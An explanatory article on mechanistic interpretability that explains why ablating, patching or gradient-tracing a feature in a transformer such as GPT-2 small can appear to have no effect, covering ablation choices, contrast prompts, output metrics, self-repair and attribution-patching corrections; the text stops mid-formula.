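# Interpreting transformer circuits: why removing or tracing a feature can appear to have no effect

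## What does it mean to trace a feature through a transformer?

A transformer is the kind of neural network used in almost all current language models. It takes in text and returns a score for every word that might come next. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the numbers that determine those scores, and a model's developers do not usually know what steps it takes to reach an answer. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out those steps. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes this work as reverse engineering, in which researchers split the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and then test it.

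Tracing a feature means finding where a single piece of information, such as the fact that a name occurs twice in a sentence, first appears in the network, which parts pass it on, and how it changes the prediction. The obvious way to test a part is to remove it. If the part carries the information and the answer depends on that information, removing it should make the answer worse. Quite often, though, the answer barely changes. This null result is ambiguous, because the part may never have mattered, or it may have mattered in a way that the removal failed to show.

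### From text to prediction

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one, called its embedding. A vector here is a list of numbers, 768 of them in GPT-2 small, the model in the example below. Each layer of the network then adds to the vector at each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats this vector as a "residual stream", the running sum of the embedding and everything that earlier layers have added at that position. The stream does no computing of its own. Components read from the stream by taking the current sum as input, and write to it by adding their output. Whatever a component writes stays in the sum for all later layers, unless a later component writes its negative.

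Attention heads are the components that move information between positions. For position $i$, a head computes a query vector from the stream at $i$ and compares it with a key vector from every position $j$ up to and including $i$. The comparison gives attention weights $A_{ij}$ that add up to one. The head then writes the following vector to position $i$, where $x_j$ is the stream at position $j$ and $W_{OV}$ is a matrix that training has fixed:

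$$\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}$$

The weights $A_{ij}$ determine which tokens the head attends to, and $W_{OV}$ determines what it copies from them. A head can therefore attend strongly to a token without copying anything relevant to the answer.

An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on one position at a time. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, applies a non-linear function, and adds a fixed vector, scaled by the result, to the stream. In GPT-2 this function stays close to zero for strongly negative inputs, so if a neuron's weighted sum is strongly negative, changing it may have almost no effect on what the neuron adds.

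Before a layer reads the stream, layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's numbers and divides by their standard deviation. Components therefore respond to the direction of the stream much more than to its length. After the last layer, the model normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary. The results are the logits, one raw score per token, which the softmax function turns into probabilities.

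Since components only ever add, the stream that the model finally reads its prediction from is a plain sum. Write $o^{l,h}$ for the output of head $h$ in layer $l$, $m^l$ for the output of the MLP in layer $l$, and $x^0$ for the embedding, all at the last position:

$$x^{\text{final}} = x^0 + \sum_{l,h} o^{l,h} + \sum_l m^l$$

The logit of a token $w$ is then, up to a constant,

$$\text{logit}(w) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\Big(x^0 \cdot u_w + \sum_{l,h} o^{l,h}\cdot u_w + \sum_l m^l \cdot u_w\Big)$$

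Here $u_w$ is the column of the unembedding matrix for $w$, with the fixed parts of the normalisation folded in, and $\sigma$ is the number by which the last normalisation divides. Each component has its own term, which researchers can read off without changing the network. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) describe this technique, called direct logit attribution, in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*.

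### Features, latents and circuits

"Feature" has no agreed definition, as Ferrando and colleagues and Sharkey and colleagues acknowledge. Most researchers mean a property of the input that the model represents, and most assume that the model represents it as a direction in the space of activations (the intermediate vectors that the network computes). If so, the more strongly the property holds, the further the activation extends along that direction, and the model represents several properties at once by adding their directions. The assumption works for many concepts, but Sharkey and colleagues cite models in which it fails for some.

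Single neurons make poor features because many of them respond to several unrelated properties. A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network can represent more features than its vectors have dimensions, as long as few features are active at once. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to separate these features. An SAE is a two-layer network trained to rebuild an activation by combining a few directions from a large dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary is called an SAE latent. A latent is part of the SAE and may not match anything the model itself uses. The rebuilt activation also differs from the original, which can make the model's predictions worse. Sharkey and colleagues report that when Gao and colleagues inserted an SAE with 16 million latents into GPT-4 in a 2024 experiment, its predictions dropped to the level of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining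 compute.

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that a researcher claims produces a given behaviour. To test the claim, the researcher switches off everything outside the circuit. If the behaviour survives, the circuit is faithful. To be complete, the circuit must also contain every part that can support the behaviour, including parts the model could do without.

### Interventions and the effects they measure

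An attention pattern can suggest a hypothesis about what the model uses, but testing the hypothesis requires changing the network. Researchers once hoped to learn what a head does from its attention weights alone. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes two 2019 studies that weakened this hope. Jain and Wallace showed that very different attention patterns could yield the same prediction. Serrano and Smith found that removing the tokens with the most attention often had minimal impact, while removing tokens with little attention sometimes caused complete failure.

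To trace a feature, researchers treat the network as a causal graph. Each component's output is a node, with an arrow to every later node that takes it as input. The causal graph is unknown in most sciences, but here researchers know every weight, so they can set any node to any value and recompute what follows. They write $\text{do}(Z = z')$ for setting component $Z$ to the value $z'$.

In ablation, the researcher tries to remove information by replacing a component's output with zeros, an average, or the value it takes on some other input. Activation patching targets a particular piece of information. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". To find the components that deal with the landmark, the researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations, then runs it on the Colosseum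 prompt and overwrites one activation, perhaps the output of one MLP layer, with the saved version. If the score for "Paris" rises and the score for "Rome" falls, that layer carries information about which landmark it is. Both prompts are in English and concern a landmark's location, so the patch preserves that information, whereas zeroing the layer would disturb it too.

The direction of a patch determines what it tests. Noising puts activations from a corrupted prompt into a run on the clean one, which tests whether the original activations are necessary to maintain the behaviour. Denoising puts clean activations into a corrupted run, which tests whether they are sufficient to restore it. An activation can pass either test and fail the other.

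A researcher can also patch a single feature and leave the rest of a component's output alone. If the feature is a direction $u$ of length one, $h$ is the present activation and $h'$ the activation from the other run, the patched activation is

$$\tilde{h} = h - (h \cdot u)\,u + (h' \cdot u)\,u$$

Only the part along $u$ changes. Leaving out the last term ablates the feature.

We can measure different things after any of these interventions. The definitions below come from causal inference, and *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) applies them to language models. Let $Y$ be the output of interest and let the intervention change $Z$ from its normal value $z$ to $z'$.

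- The **total effect** is the change in $Y$ when the researcher sets $Z$ to $z'$ and lets everything after it respond: $Y(\text{do}(Z=z')) - Y$. This is what an ordinary ablation measures.
- The **direct effect** is the change in $Y$ when the researcher sets $Z$ to $z'$ and holds all other components at their original values.
- The **indirect effect** is the complement: $Z$ keeps its normal value, while the later components take the values that they would have had after the intervention.

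Only components at the last position can have a direct effect, because information at earlier positions has to pass through an attention head to get there. The direct effect of a last-position component follows from the sum above, since zeroing the component with $\sigma$ held fixed removes exactly its own term.

The same sum relates the direct and total effects. Ablating $Z$ leaves earlier components unchanged, so if $\sigma$ also stays fixed, the total effect equals the direct effect plus the changes in the terms of all later components. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the right answer leads a wrong one by 3.5 logits: 2.0 from component A, 0.5 from a later component B, and 1.0 from the rest. Zeroing A while holding B fixed reduces the lead to 1.5, a direct effect of −2.0. If B can respond and its term rises to 2.3, the lead is 3.3, and the total effect is only −0.2. In practice, $\sigma$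 also changes. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) estimates that this change alone offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though with very noisy data.

### The running example: Mary and John

The best-studied case is how GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, finishes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) sets out to explain this. The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). GPT-2 small is tiny by present standards, but researchers still use the task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) chose it because the answer is a single token, templates let the experimenter vary names and places in a controlled way, and there is a known circuit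 to compare with.

The usual measure is the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Wang and colleagues found an average difference of 3.56 across 100,000 sentences, and the model gave the indirect object the higher logit in 99.3% of cases. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

A person could solve the task by listing the names in the sentence, crossing out the one that occurs twice, and answering with the one left. Wang and colleagues argue that the model does something close to this with a circuit of 26 heads. They traced the circuit backwards from the output, but it is easier to follow forwards.

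The signal starts at the second "John", where duplicate-token heads attend back to the first "John" and write out its position. Induction heads supply the same signal indirectly. Previous-token heads have already copied information about the first "John" onto the next word, "went", and the induction heads find that word by matching this information with the second "John". At the final word, "to", S-inhibition heads (S for subject) attend to the second "John" and copy the signal from it. Their output enters the queries of the name-mover heads and reduces those heads' attention to "John". The name movers therefore attend mostly to "Mary", with an average attention weight of 0.59, and copy the name to the output.

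The evidence for the copying comes from the weights. Wang and colleagues multiplied the stream at a name by a name mover's $W_{OV}$ matrix and converted the result into logits. For each of the three name movers, the name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

Wang and colleagues successfully traced a feature in an experiment on the S-inhibition heads. These heads could pass on which name to avoid or which position to avoid. The researchers built sentences that reversed one signal and kept the other, then patched the heads' outputs from those sentences into normal runs. Reversing the name signal lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to 1.77. Reversing the position signal lowered it to −0.99, giving "John" the higher logit. The position of the first "John" is thus a feature with a known source and a known reader, and changing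 it changes the answer.

Two more groups of heads complete the circuit. Negative name-mover heads write against the name they attend to, which lowers the score of the right answer. Backup name-mover heads contribute little in the intact model but more once the name movers are removed. The whole circuit, run by itself, keeps 87% of the full model's logit difference. Wang and colleagues concentrated on attention heads and left the role of the MLP layers mostly unexplained.

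### The puzzle

Wang and colleagues found the name movers by path patching, a form of activation patching that changes a component's output only along chosen routes. They used it to measure each head's effect on the logits with all other attention heads frozen. (The MLP layers could still respond, so their "direct effect" is slightly broader than the one defined above.) The three name movers had the largest positive effects of any heads, yet ablating all three at once reduced the logit difference by only 5%. The ablation replaced the heads' outputs with averages over sentences that contained three unrelated names.

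The MLP layers gave a similar result in the same study. The model still did the task well when any single MLP layer except the first was removed, but it could not do the task at all when every MLP layer after the first was removed.

McGrath and colleagues found the same problem on a larger scale in 2023, in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport a player played, and measured each attention and MLP layer's effect on the logit of the model's top answer in two ways. One measure was the layer's direct contribution to that logit, and the other was the drop in the logit after they ablated the layer. They expected the drop to be at least as large as the direct contribution, because ablation removes that contribution and may also disrupt later layers that depend on it. For most prompts and layers the drop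 was smaller, and outside the late layers the two measures correlated poorly.

Both experiments used models that are now old, but the difficulty of interpretation remains. Kadem and Zheng still listed it in 2026 as one of the limits of head ablation. If the effect of removing one component depends on which others are present, no single removal can establish how important that component is.

Several explanations are possible for a null result, and more than one can hold in the same experiment:

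- The choice of replacement value, prompt or output measure may hide an effect that is really there.
- A gradient estimate, which researchers often use as a cheap substitute for running every ablation, may come out near zero where the ablation itself would show an effect.
- The activations may contain information that a researcher can decode but that nothing later in the model uses.
- Another component may carry the same signal.
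- The ablation may have removed only part of the feature.
- Later components may change what they write and so make up part of the loss, which researchers call self-repair.
- The offsetting part may already have been active in the intact model, as in erasure, where a later component writes against an earlier one and has less to oppose once the earlier one is gone.
- The change may reach later layers and then cancel against other changes, or end in neurons and normalisation steps that absorb it.
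- The method that draws the circuit may leave out connections, so that a feature appears to lead nowhere.

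## Can the choice of ablation, prompt or measure hide a real effect?

Wang and colleagues' finding that the three name movers can be removed at a cost of only 5% depends on how they removed the heads and how they scored the result. Other decisions could have produced another number. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices behind any ablation of a circuit:

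- how finely to divide the model
- whether to replace a component's whole output or only what it sends to one later component (an edge)
- what value to insert
- at which token positions
- whether to destroy the clean signal or restore it
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

They compared seven earlier circuit studies, and no two had made the same six choices.

### What each kind of ablation removes

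| Replacement value | What it removes | What it leaves or adds |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | The whole output | Later components may receive a sum unlike any in training |
| Mean over a set of prompts | Whatever varies across the set | Whatever is the same in every prompt of the set |
| Resample (value from a random prompt of the same task) | Information about the present prompt | Anything constant, plus information about the wrong prompt |
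| Matched counterfactual (value from a paired prompt) | Whatever differs between the two prompts | Everything that the two prompts share |

Information that stays constant across inputs can matter a great deal. Miller and colleagues show this in a tiny transformer whose weights were compiled rather than trained, so its algorithm is known exactly. At each position in a string, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One attention head uses the tokens' positions, which are the same for every string. Resampling the connection that carries this information replaces it with an identical copy and changes nothing, while zeroing the connection destroys it. An earlier study had counted the connection as part of the true circuit and penalized three automated search methods for missing it, although all three relied on resampling or an approximation to it. When Miller and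 colleagues counted only the connections that resampling can reveal, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly. Similarly, mean ablation on the Mary and John task may show no effect for a component that makes the model predict a name of any kind.

Zeroing avoids this problem but can do damage of its own. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two ways in which a replacement value can hurt a model. Deletion is the loss of information about the prompt. Spoofing is the insertion of false information, so that later components compute as if for a different prompt, or receive a combination of inputs that never occurred in training. Only deletion measures what the component contributed. To isolate it, they replace the output of component $A$ with the constant that does the least harm:

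$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathcal{L}(M_A(x,a),\, M(x))\big]$$

Here $M(x)$ is the intact model's output on prompt $x$, $M_A(x,a)$ is its output with $A$ set to $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is a distance between the two. Gradient descent, starting from the mean, finds $a^*$, the constant with the lowest average loss. No replacement independent of the prompt, whether zero, the mean or a random sample, can have a lower average loss than $a^*$, so any extra loss from such a replacement must come from spoofing.

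The extra loss was large. For the median component on the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small, the loss from optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss from zeroing, 17.7% of the loss from resampling, 33.0% of the loss from mean ablation and 88.9% of the loss from matched counterfactuals.

If zeroing a component leaves the whole output distribution unchanged, optimal ablation would have no effect either, because it can't do more harm than zeroing. Spoofing, the false information an ablation can introduce, exaggerates effects on the output distribution but doesn't hide them. It can exaggerate or hide effects on the logit difference, because the false information may happen to favour the right answer. Optimal ablation makes null results more likely, because the best constant preserves whatever the component contributes equally to every prompt.

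In newer models, the choice of ablation matters in some experiments and barely in others. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, removed circuits from five models of about 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks, and the accuracy drops under zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.97. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied prompts whose examples teach a model to add one to every sum. Removing the responsible heads left accuracy at 0% on the altered sums and 100% on ordinary addition, whether the replacement was zero, a mean or a value specific to each prompt. In *Circuit Condensation* (2026), however, mean ablation of everything outside the circuit gave an accuracy of 0.00 on docstring completion (predicting the next argument name in a piece of Python documentation) in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, but 0.92 in Llama-3.2-1B. The paper suggests that sensitivity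 to the replacement value grows with the number of connections ablated. If so, the value matters more when a researcher ablates nearly the whole model to test a circuit than when they remove a single head.

An ablation can also damage a model so badly that there is no effect left to measure. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits for copying a repeated sequence from five Pythia models, using rare tokens for some and common tokens for others. When the researchers resampled everything outside the circuit, connections found for only one frequency range raised accuracy on that range by 0.016 to 0.029 more than on others. Under zero ablation the difference shrank to 0.012 or less, but zeroing also pushed the larger models close to chance accuracy, where any difference would be small. Mean ablation gives better evidence that the advantage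 was an artefact, because it kept the models working and still showed no significant difference.

### Contrast prompts and token positions

When a researcher patches a feature direction $u$ from another prompt, the activation changes by exactly $(h' \cdot u - h \cdot u)\,u$. If both prompts have the feature to the same degree, this change is zero, however much the model depends on the feature. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts can find components that represent which leader it is, but not components that represent that the person is a politician or that the answer should be a country, because the prompts share those features.

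Zhang and Nanda (2023) show in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* that the choice of prompt pair can hide components known to matter. They patched each head of GPT-2 small on 500 Mary and John prompts and counted a head as detected if its effect lay two standard deviations from the average. When they made the corrupted prompt by changing the second "John" to "Mary", they found at most one of the three name mover heads, whether they measured probability or the logit difference. When they changed the first "John" and the "Mary" instead, almost every variant of the method found all three. Their explanation is that patching with the first pair traces which of the two names is the answer, while patching with the second traces where the model handles the names themselves.

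Patching at the wrong token position can also produce a null result. Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so every activation before the first differing token is identical in the two runs, and patching there has exactly zero effect. Patching a later position can also fail if the relevant signal hasn't reached it yet. In the Mary and John circuit, the signal that "John" is a repeat stays at the second "John" until the S-inhibition heads copy it to the final word, so a patch at the final word in an earlier layer misses it. If the two prompts split into different numbers of tokens, the patch may be applied to the wrong word.

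Instead of using a second prompt, some researchers add random noise to the embeddings of the important words. The results can differ a lot from those with a real prompt. When Zhang and Nanda restored groups of MLP layers in GPT-2 XL on prompts that call for a fact, the largest effect was two to five times higher with noise than with a replaced name. Noise also produced a clear peak around layer 16 that hardly appeared with replacement. They suspect that noise breaks the mechanism being studied. On the Mary and John task, noise made the name movers divide their attention between "Mary" (0.26) and "John" (0.21) instead of attending mostly to one name. Restoring the S-inhibition heads then recovered about half of the logit difference, compared with all of it after a name replacement.

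Noise can also hide effects by making important layers look weaker, and it can make unimportant layers look stronger. Li and Janson repeated the factual-recall experiment in GPT-2 XL with an optimal constant in place of the noise. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token then recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, while no group of five attention layers recovered more than 20.2% under noise. Around layers 15 to 23, restoration recovered 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise.

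Details irrelevant to the task can change a result. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports that changing only the names in the Mary and John prompts changed the circuit found by edge attribution patching, a gradient-based search. A different circuit does not necessarily mean a different mechanism. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) tried four ways of corrupting repeated sequences in a protein model and found that the choice affected the circuit's size more than the mechanism it implemented.

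### Probability, logit difference and KL divergence

Suppose that an ablation lowers the logit difference from 8 to 5. If we consider only the two candidate answers, a logit difference of $d$ gives the right one a probability of

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}$$

so the probability falls from 0.9997 to 0.9933. On a plot of probabilities, this would look like a null result. Yet the odds in favour of the right answer have dropped from about 2,980 to 1 to about 150 to 1. The same loss of 3 logits is dramatic if it happens near the point where the two answers are level:

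| Logit difference | Probability of right answer | KL divergence | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 → 5 | 0.9997 → 0.9933 | 0.005 | Same |
| 1.5 → −1.5 | 0.82 → 0.18 | 0.95 | Changes |

KL divergence compares the entire distribution of the intact model, $P$, with that of the altered one, $Q$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_w P(w)\,\ln\frac{P(w)}{Q(w)}$$

KL divergence can also miss a real effect when little probability moves, because it weights each token by its probability. Accuracy is even less sensitive, since it doesn't change until the top answer does. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference because components contribute additively to logits. A component that adds 3 to a logit does so regardless of what the other components contribute, but its effect on the probability depends on the existing total.

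Zhang and Nanda found that probability can also hide the effect of negative name movers, the heads that lower the score of the right answer. The right name had an average probability of only 0.03 in their corrupted run, so restoring a harmful head could lower that average by at most 0.03. Restoring head 11.10 lowered it by 0.022, just short of the detection threshold of about 0.027, but the head was easy to detect with the logit difference. The measure also affected where an effect seemed to be. In the factual-recall experiment, the effect at the last token of the subject was 4.33 times the effect at the middle tokens by probability, and 1.22 times by logit difference.

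The logit difference between "Mary" and "John" can miss real effects. It doesn't change when a head raises both logits equally, or when an ablation only makes a third word the most likely answer. KL divergence would detect the second change. The logit difference can also suggest a recovery that didn't happen. In a corrupted run the model usually favours the wrong answer, so a patch that only damages the model will lower that answer's logit and increase the logit difference. Heimersheim and Nanda advise computing several measures and looking at each answer's logit separately.

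### Averages and faithfulness scores

An ablation might lower the logit difference by 2 in sentences that begin "Mary and John" and raise it by 2 in sentences that begin "John and Mary". With equal numbers of each, the average change is zero, even though the logit difference changed on every prompt. Averaging the absolute changes instead gives 2.

Miller and colleagues found that the faithfulness of the Mary and John circuit varied widely between prompts. Its average score looked good, but on many individual prompts the circuit kept a far higher or lower percentage of the full model's logit difference than the average, in a few cases tens of thousands of percent. The score was also consistently higher for one order of the names than for the other.

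Percentages become extreme when the full model's logit difference is close to zero, and the score then depends heavily on whether the averaging is done before or after calculating percentages. Suppose, with invented values, that ablation changes the logit difference from 4 to 3 on one prompt and from 0.1 to 0.4 on another. Averaging the logit differences first gives a score of 83%, while averaging the two percentages gives 238%. *Mechanistic Circuit Identification for Controllable Data Generation* (2026) reports the same problem in measuring how far an ablation closed the gap between high-scoring and low-scoring samples. For one type of score, the original gap was just 0.00485, so the ratio became extremely large. The mean absolute change per sample showed a clear effect of the circuit.

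Miller and colleagues found that Wang and colleagues' 87% score for the whole circuit depended heavily on how the ablation was done. They varied whether they cut whole components or single connections, whether they inserted averages or resampled values, and whether they distinguished between token positions. Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others gave scores below 0%. The version closest to Wang and colleagues' own description of the circuit, with single connections at specific positions, had a median score well over 100%. Even using more prompts to compute the averages raised the score.

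Under older kinds of ablation, automated searches found circuits smaller than the manual one with 84–85% less loss, which would make the manual circuit look poor. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less loss. Li and Janson attribute part of the gap between manual and automated circuits to spoofing, in which the values that replace a removed component mislead the rest of the model.

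A loose test can also hide the damage from removing connections. Bayat Makou and colleagues scored their circuits in two ways. The strict test cut every connection outside the circuit. The loose test, which they describe as the usual one, kept all outgoing connections of any component that had at least one connection in the circuit. Accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher on the loose test, because information could still flow through connections that had been left out of the circuit as unnecessary. The circuit that a search method finds also depends on the method's settings. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), researchers changed how one method averaged its scores and which replacement value it used. Only 8.6% of the connections found with either the new or the usual settings were found with both.

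### How to rule this explanation out

The easiest check is to use the existing runs to compute the logit difference, the separate logits, the KL divergence and the absolute change on each prompt. The next is to repeat the ablation with a different replacement value. An effect that appears under zeroing but not under mean ablation may come from something constant that the component supplies, or from spoofing. Optimal ablation does not completely separate the two, because it also preserves constants. A second contrast pair that changes the feature and as little else as possible tests whether the first pair could reveal it.

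Unlike these checks, a positive control can show that the experiment could have detected an effect. It is an intervention known to change the output, run with the same prompts, positions and measure. For the Mary and John task, a researcher could reverse the position signal in the S-inhibition heads, which makes the model favour "John". In any model, a researcher can overwrite the entire residual stream at the chosen layer and position with its value from the other prompt. After the last layer, at the last token, this must reproduce the other prompt's output exactly, or the code is faulty. If overwriting the stream at an earlier point has no effect, the two prompts probably do not differ there in a way that later layers use, and a null result for one component at that point is uninformative.

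As a positive control for their whole procedure, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on an artificial task in which one cue calls for copying from the prompt and another for recalling a memorised answer. Direct ablations confirmed that six models used different groups of components for the two rules. The procedure detected this difference, although it had found no real difference between rare and common tokens.

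A random control tests whether removing a component does more damage than removing randomly chosen parts of the same size. Li and Subramani removed random sets with the same numbers of heads and MLP layers as each circuit. For true-or-false logic puzzles, removing the circuit did little more harm than removing a random set. But the intact models got only 57% to 88% of these puzzles right, and guessing gives about 50%, so there was not much accuracy to lose.

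That is a reason to report the smallest effect an experiment could have detected. In the copying study by Bayat Makou and colleagues, the test had an 80% chance of detecting an accuracy advantage of 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model, and could easily have missed a smaller one.

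## Can a gradient estimate miss an effect that a real ablation would show?

Every ablation described so far requires running the altered model. Searching a whole model this way needs one run for each component on each pair of prompts, which quickly takes too much compute. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 connections between components in GPT-2 small. For Chinchilla 70B, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations on a single prompt of 1,024 tokens. Researchers therefore often estimate effects from a gradient instead, so a component may score near zero without anyone having ablated it.

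### Attribution patching

Attribution patching replaces the ablation with a straight-line extrapolation. Let $a$ be a component's activation on the clean prompt, $a'$ its activation on the corrupted prompt, and $M$ the output measure, such as the logit difference. The real effect of the patch is $\Delta = M(a') - M(a)$, with all later layers recomputed. The estimate is

$$\hat{\Delta} = (a' - a)\cdot \nabla_a M$$

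The gradient $\nabla_a M$, measured in the clean run, gives the rate at which $M$ changes as each number in the activation changes. One backward pass computes this gradient for every component at once, so scoring the whole model takes two forward passes (one per prompt) and one backward pass. Activation patching needs a separate forward pass for each component.

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) applied the method to connections and called it edge attribution patching (EAP). EAP scores a connection from component $u$ to component $v$ by multiplying the change in $u$'s output by the gradient with respect to $v$'s input. The connections with the largest absolute scores form the circuit.

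Gradient estimates can match the effects of real patches poorly. When Syed and colleagues compared the two on docstring completion in a small model, the R-squared was 0.27 for the edges plotted. The line of best fit had a slope of 0.531, which they interpret to mean that the estimates were about twice as large as the real effects. Even so, on two of three tasks, EAP was better at recovering the circuits that humans had found than ACDC, a search that actually patches connections.

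Overestimating a component's effect does little harm, because a researcher who ablates the top-scoring components will discover the mistake. But if the gradient estimate is too low, the component may never score high enough to be ablated. Kramár and colleagues looked for such underestimates in the Pythia models and identified two causes, saturation and cancellation.

### Saturation

Suppose an attention head chooses between two tokens, and the first has a score 10 higher than the second. The softmax turns a gap of $s$ into an attention weight of $w = 1/(1+e^{-s})$ on the first token. With $s = 10$, that weight is 0.99995, and the slope there is $w(1-w)$, or about 0.000045. Now suppose patching the head's query reverses the gap to −10, a change of −20. Attribution patching predicts that the weight will fall by $20 \times 0.000045$, or about 0.0009. The weight actually falls from 0.99995 to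 0.00005, about 1,100 times the predicted drop, so the head now attends almost entirely to the other token.

Kramár and colleagues found many queries and keys in Pythia-12B with large real effects but low gradient estimates. Patching these often changed the attention weights a lot. A gradient estimate can also miss the effect of a neuron whose input is strongly negative, because the activation function is almost flat there.

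The output measure can be flat too. The KL divergence between the intact model's output and itself is zero, its lowest possible value. Its gradient in the clean run is therefore zero for every component, and so is every score. Syed and colleagues avoided this by using measures such as the logit difference.

### Cancellation in the estimate

The gradient adds up the effects along every path from a component to the output, some positive and some negative. If the real effects nearly cancel, a small error in estimating one of them can make the estimated total much smaller than the real one.

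In the invented example from the first section, ablating component A has a direct effect of −2.0, component B then contributes 1.8 more, and the total effect is −0.2. If the gradient overestimates B's response by 11%, the estimated total effect is $-2.0 + 1.998 = -0.002$, a hundredth of the true effect. A real ablation would still show the loss of 0.2, whereas it would show no loss if the effects cancelled completely in the model's own forward pass.

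To keep estimates with opposite signs from cancelling across prompts as well, Kramár and colleagues average their absolute values.

### How AtP\* corrects the two failures

Kramár and colleagues call their improved method AtP\*. It corrects saturation by recomputing the softmax exactly and using the gradient only for what comes after it. For queries, this works as follows:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and save the queries.
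2. Run it on the clean prompt and save the keys and attention weights.
3. Combine the corrupted queries with the clean keys to get new attention weights.
4. Subtract the clean weights from the new ones, and multiply the difference by the gradient of the output measure with respect to the attention weights.

In the example above, step 3 gives the correct weight of 0.00005. For keys, the method changes one key at a time and keeps the clean queries. An efficient version handles all queries and keys with less compute than two extra forward passes.

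For cancellation, AtP\* uses a procedure called GradDrop. During the backward pass, it sets the gradient through one layer's output to zero, so that the estimates leave out every path through that layer. It repeats this for each of the model's $L$ layers and combines the results:

$$\hat{c} = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \big|\hat{\Delta}_{-\ell}\big|$$

Here $\hat{\Delta}_{-\ell}$ is the estimate without layer $\ell$. The divisor is $L-1$ because dropping a component's own layer always gives zero for that component. If A and B are in different layers of a 12-layer model, dropping B's layer gives 2.0, dropping A's gives 0, and dropping any of the other ten gives 0.002. The score is $2.02/11$, or about 0.18, which is high enough for A to be noticed. It is close to the true 0.2 only by coincidence, since the score depends on the number of layers.

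GradDrop needs $L$ additional backward passes. On a prompt asking for Barcelona's country, it greatly improved the scores of three neurons that plain attribution patching had badly underestimated. Two of them had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, as expected if direct and indirect effects were cancelling. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect paths. GradDrop helps less when researchers average over many prompts, because the cancellation tends to vary by prompt. For attention components on the Barcelona prompt, most of the improvement came from recomputing the softmax.

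Kramár and colleagues tested how well AtP\* ranks components, but not how close its scores are to the real effect sizes. They are less confident in gradient estimates for whole layers, where a patch makes a larger change and the response is less likely to be linear. They suggest using ordinary patching for whole layers.

### Averaging the gradient between the two prompts

Another remedy for saturation is to measure the gradient at several points between the clean and corrupted inputs. Hanna and colleagues' version, EAP-IG (IG for integrated gradients), blends the token embeddings $z$ and $z'$ of the two prompts in $m$ different proportions. The score of a connection from $u$ to $v$ is

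$$(a'_u - a_u)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v M\Big(z' + \frac{k}{m}(z - z')\Big)$$

If the score gap in the attention example moved from −10 to 10 in equal steps, $m = 5$ would mean measuring the slope at −6, −2, 2, 6 and 10. The slopes at −2 and 2 are about 0.105, and the average over all five points is 0.043. Multiplying that average by the total change of 20 gives a predicted fall in the attention weight of 0.86, much closer to the real value of almost 1.

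Hanna and colleagues also used five steps, which makes the method take about five times as much computation as EAP. It also works with KL divergence, because the gradient is no longer zero at the blended inputs. On six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG circuits were at least as faithful as EAP circuits, and on many of the tasks they were more faithful. Circuits found with real patches were sometimes more faithful than both.

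*EAP-GP* (2025) also aims to avoid flat regions, using the gradients to adjust the path between the two inputs instead of fixing a straight line. *Beyond Patching* (2026) points out that EAP and EAP-IG both need a corrupted prompt that aligns with the clean one. A poor contrast pair can therefore still hide an effect.

### A second-order correction

Attribution patching assumes that the output responds along a straight line. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add a term for the curve. With $\delta = a' - a$ and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of $M$ with respect to the activation, the error is

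$$\Delta - \hat{\Delta} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta + \Phi(\delta)$$

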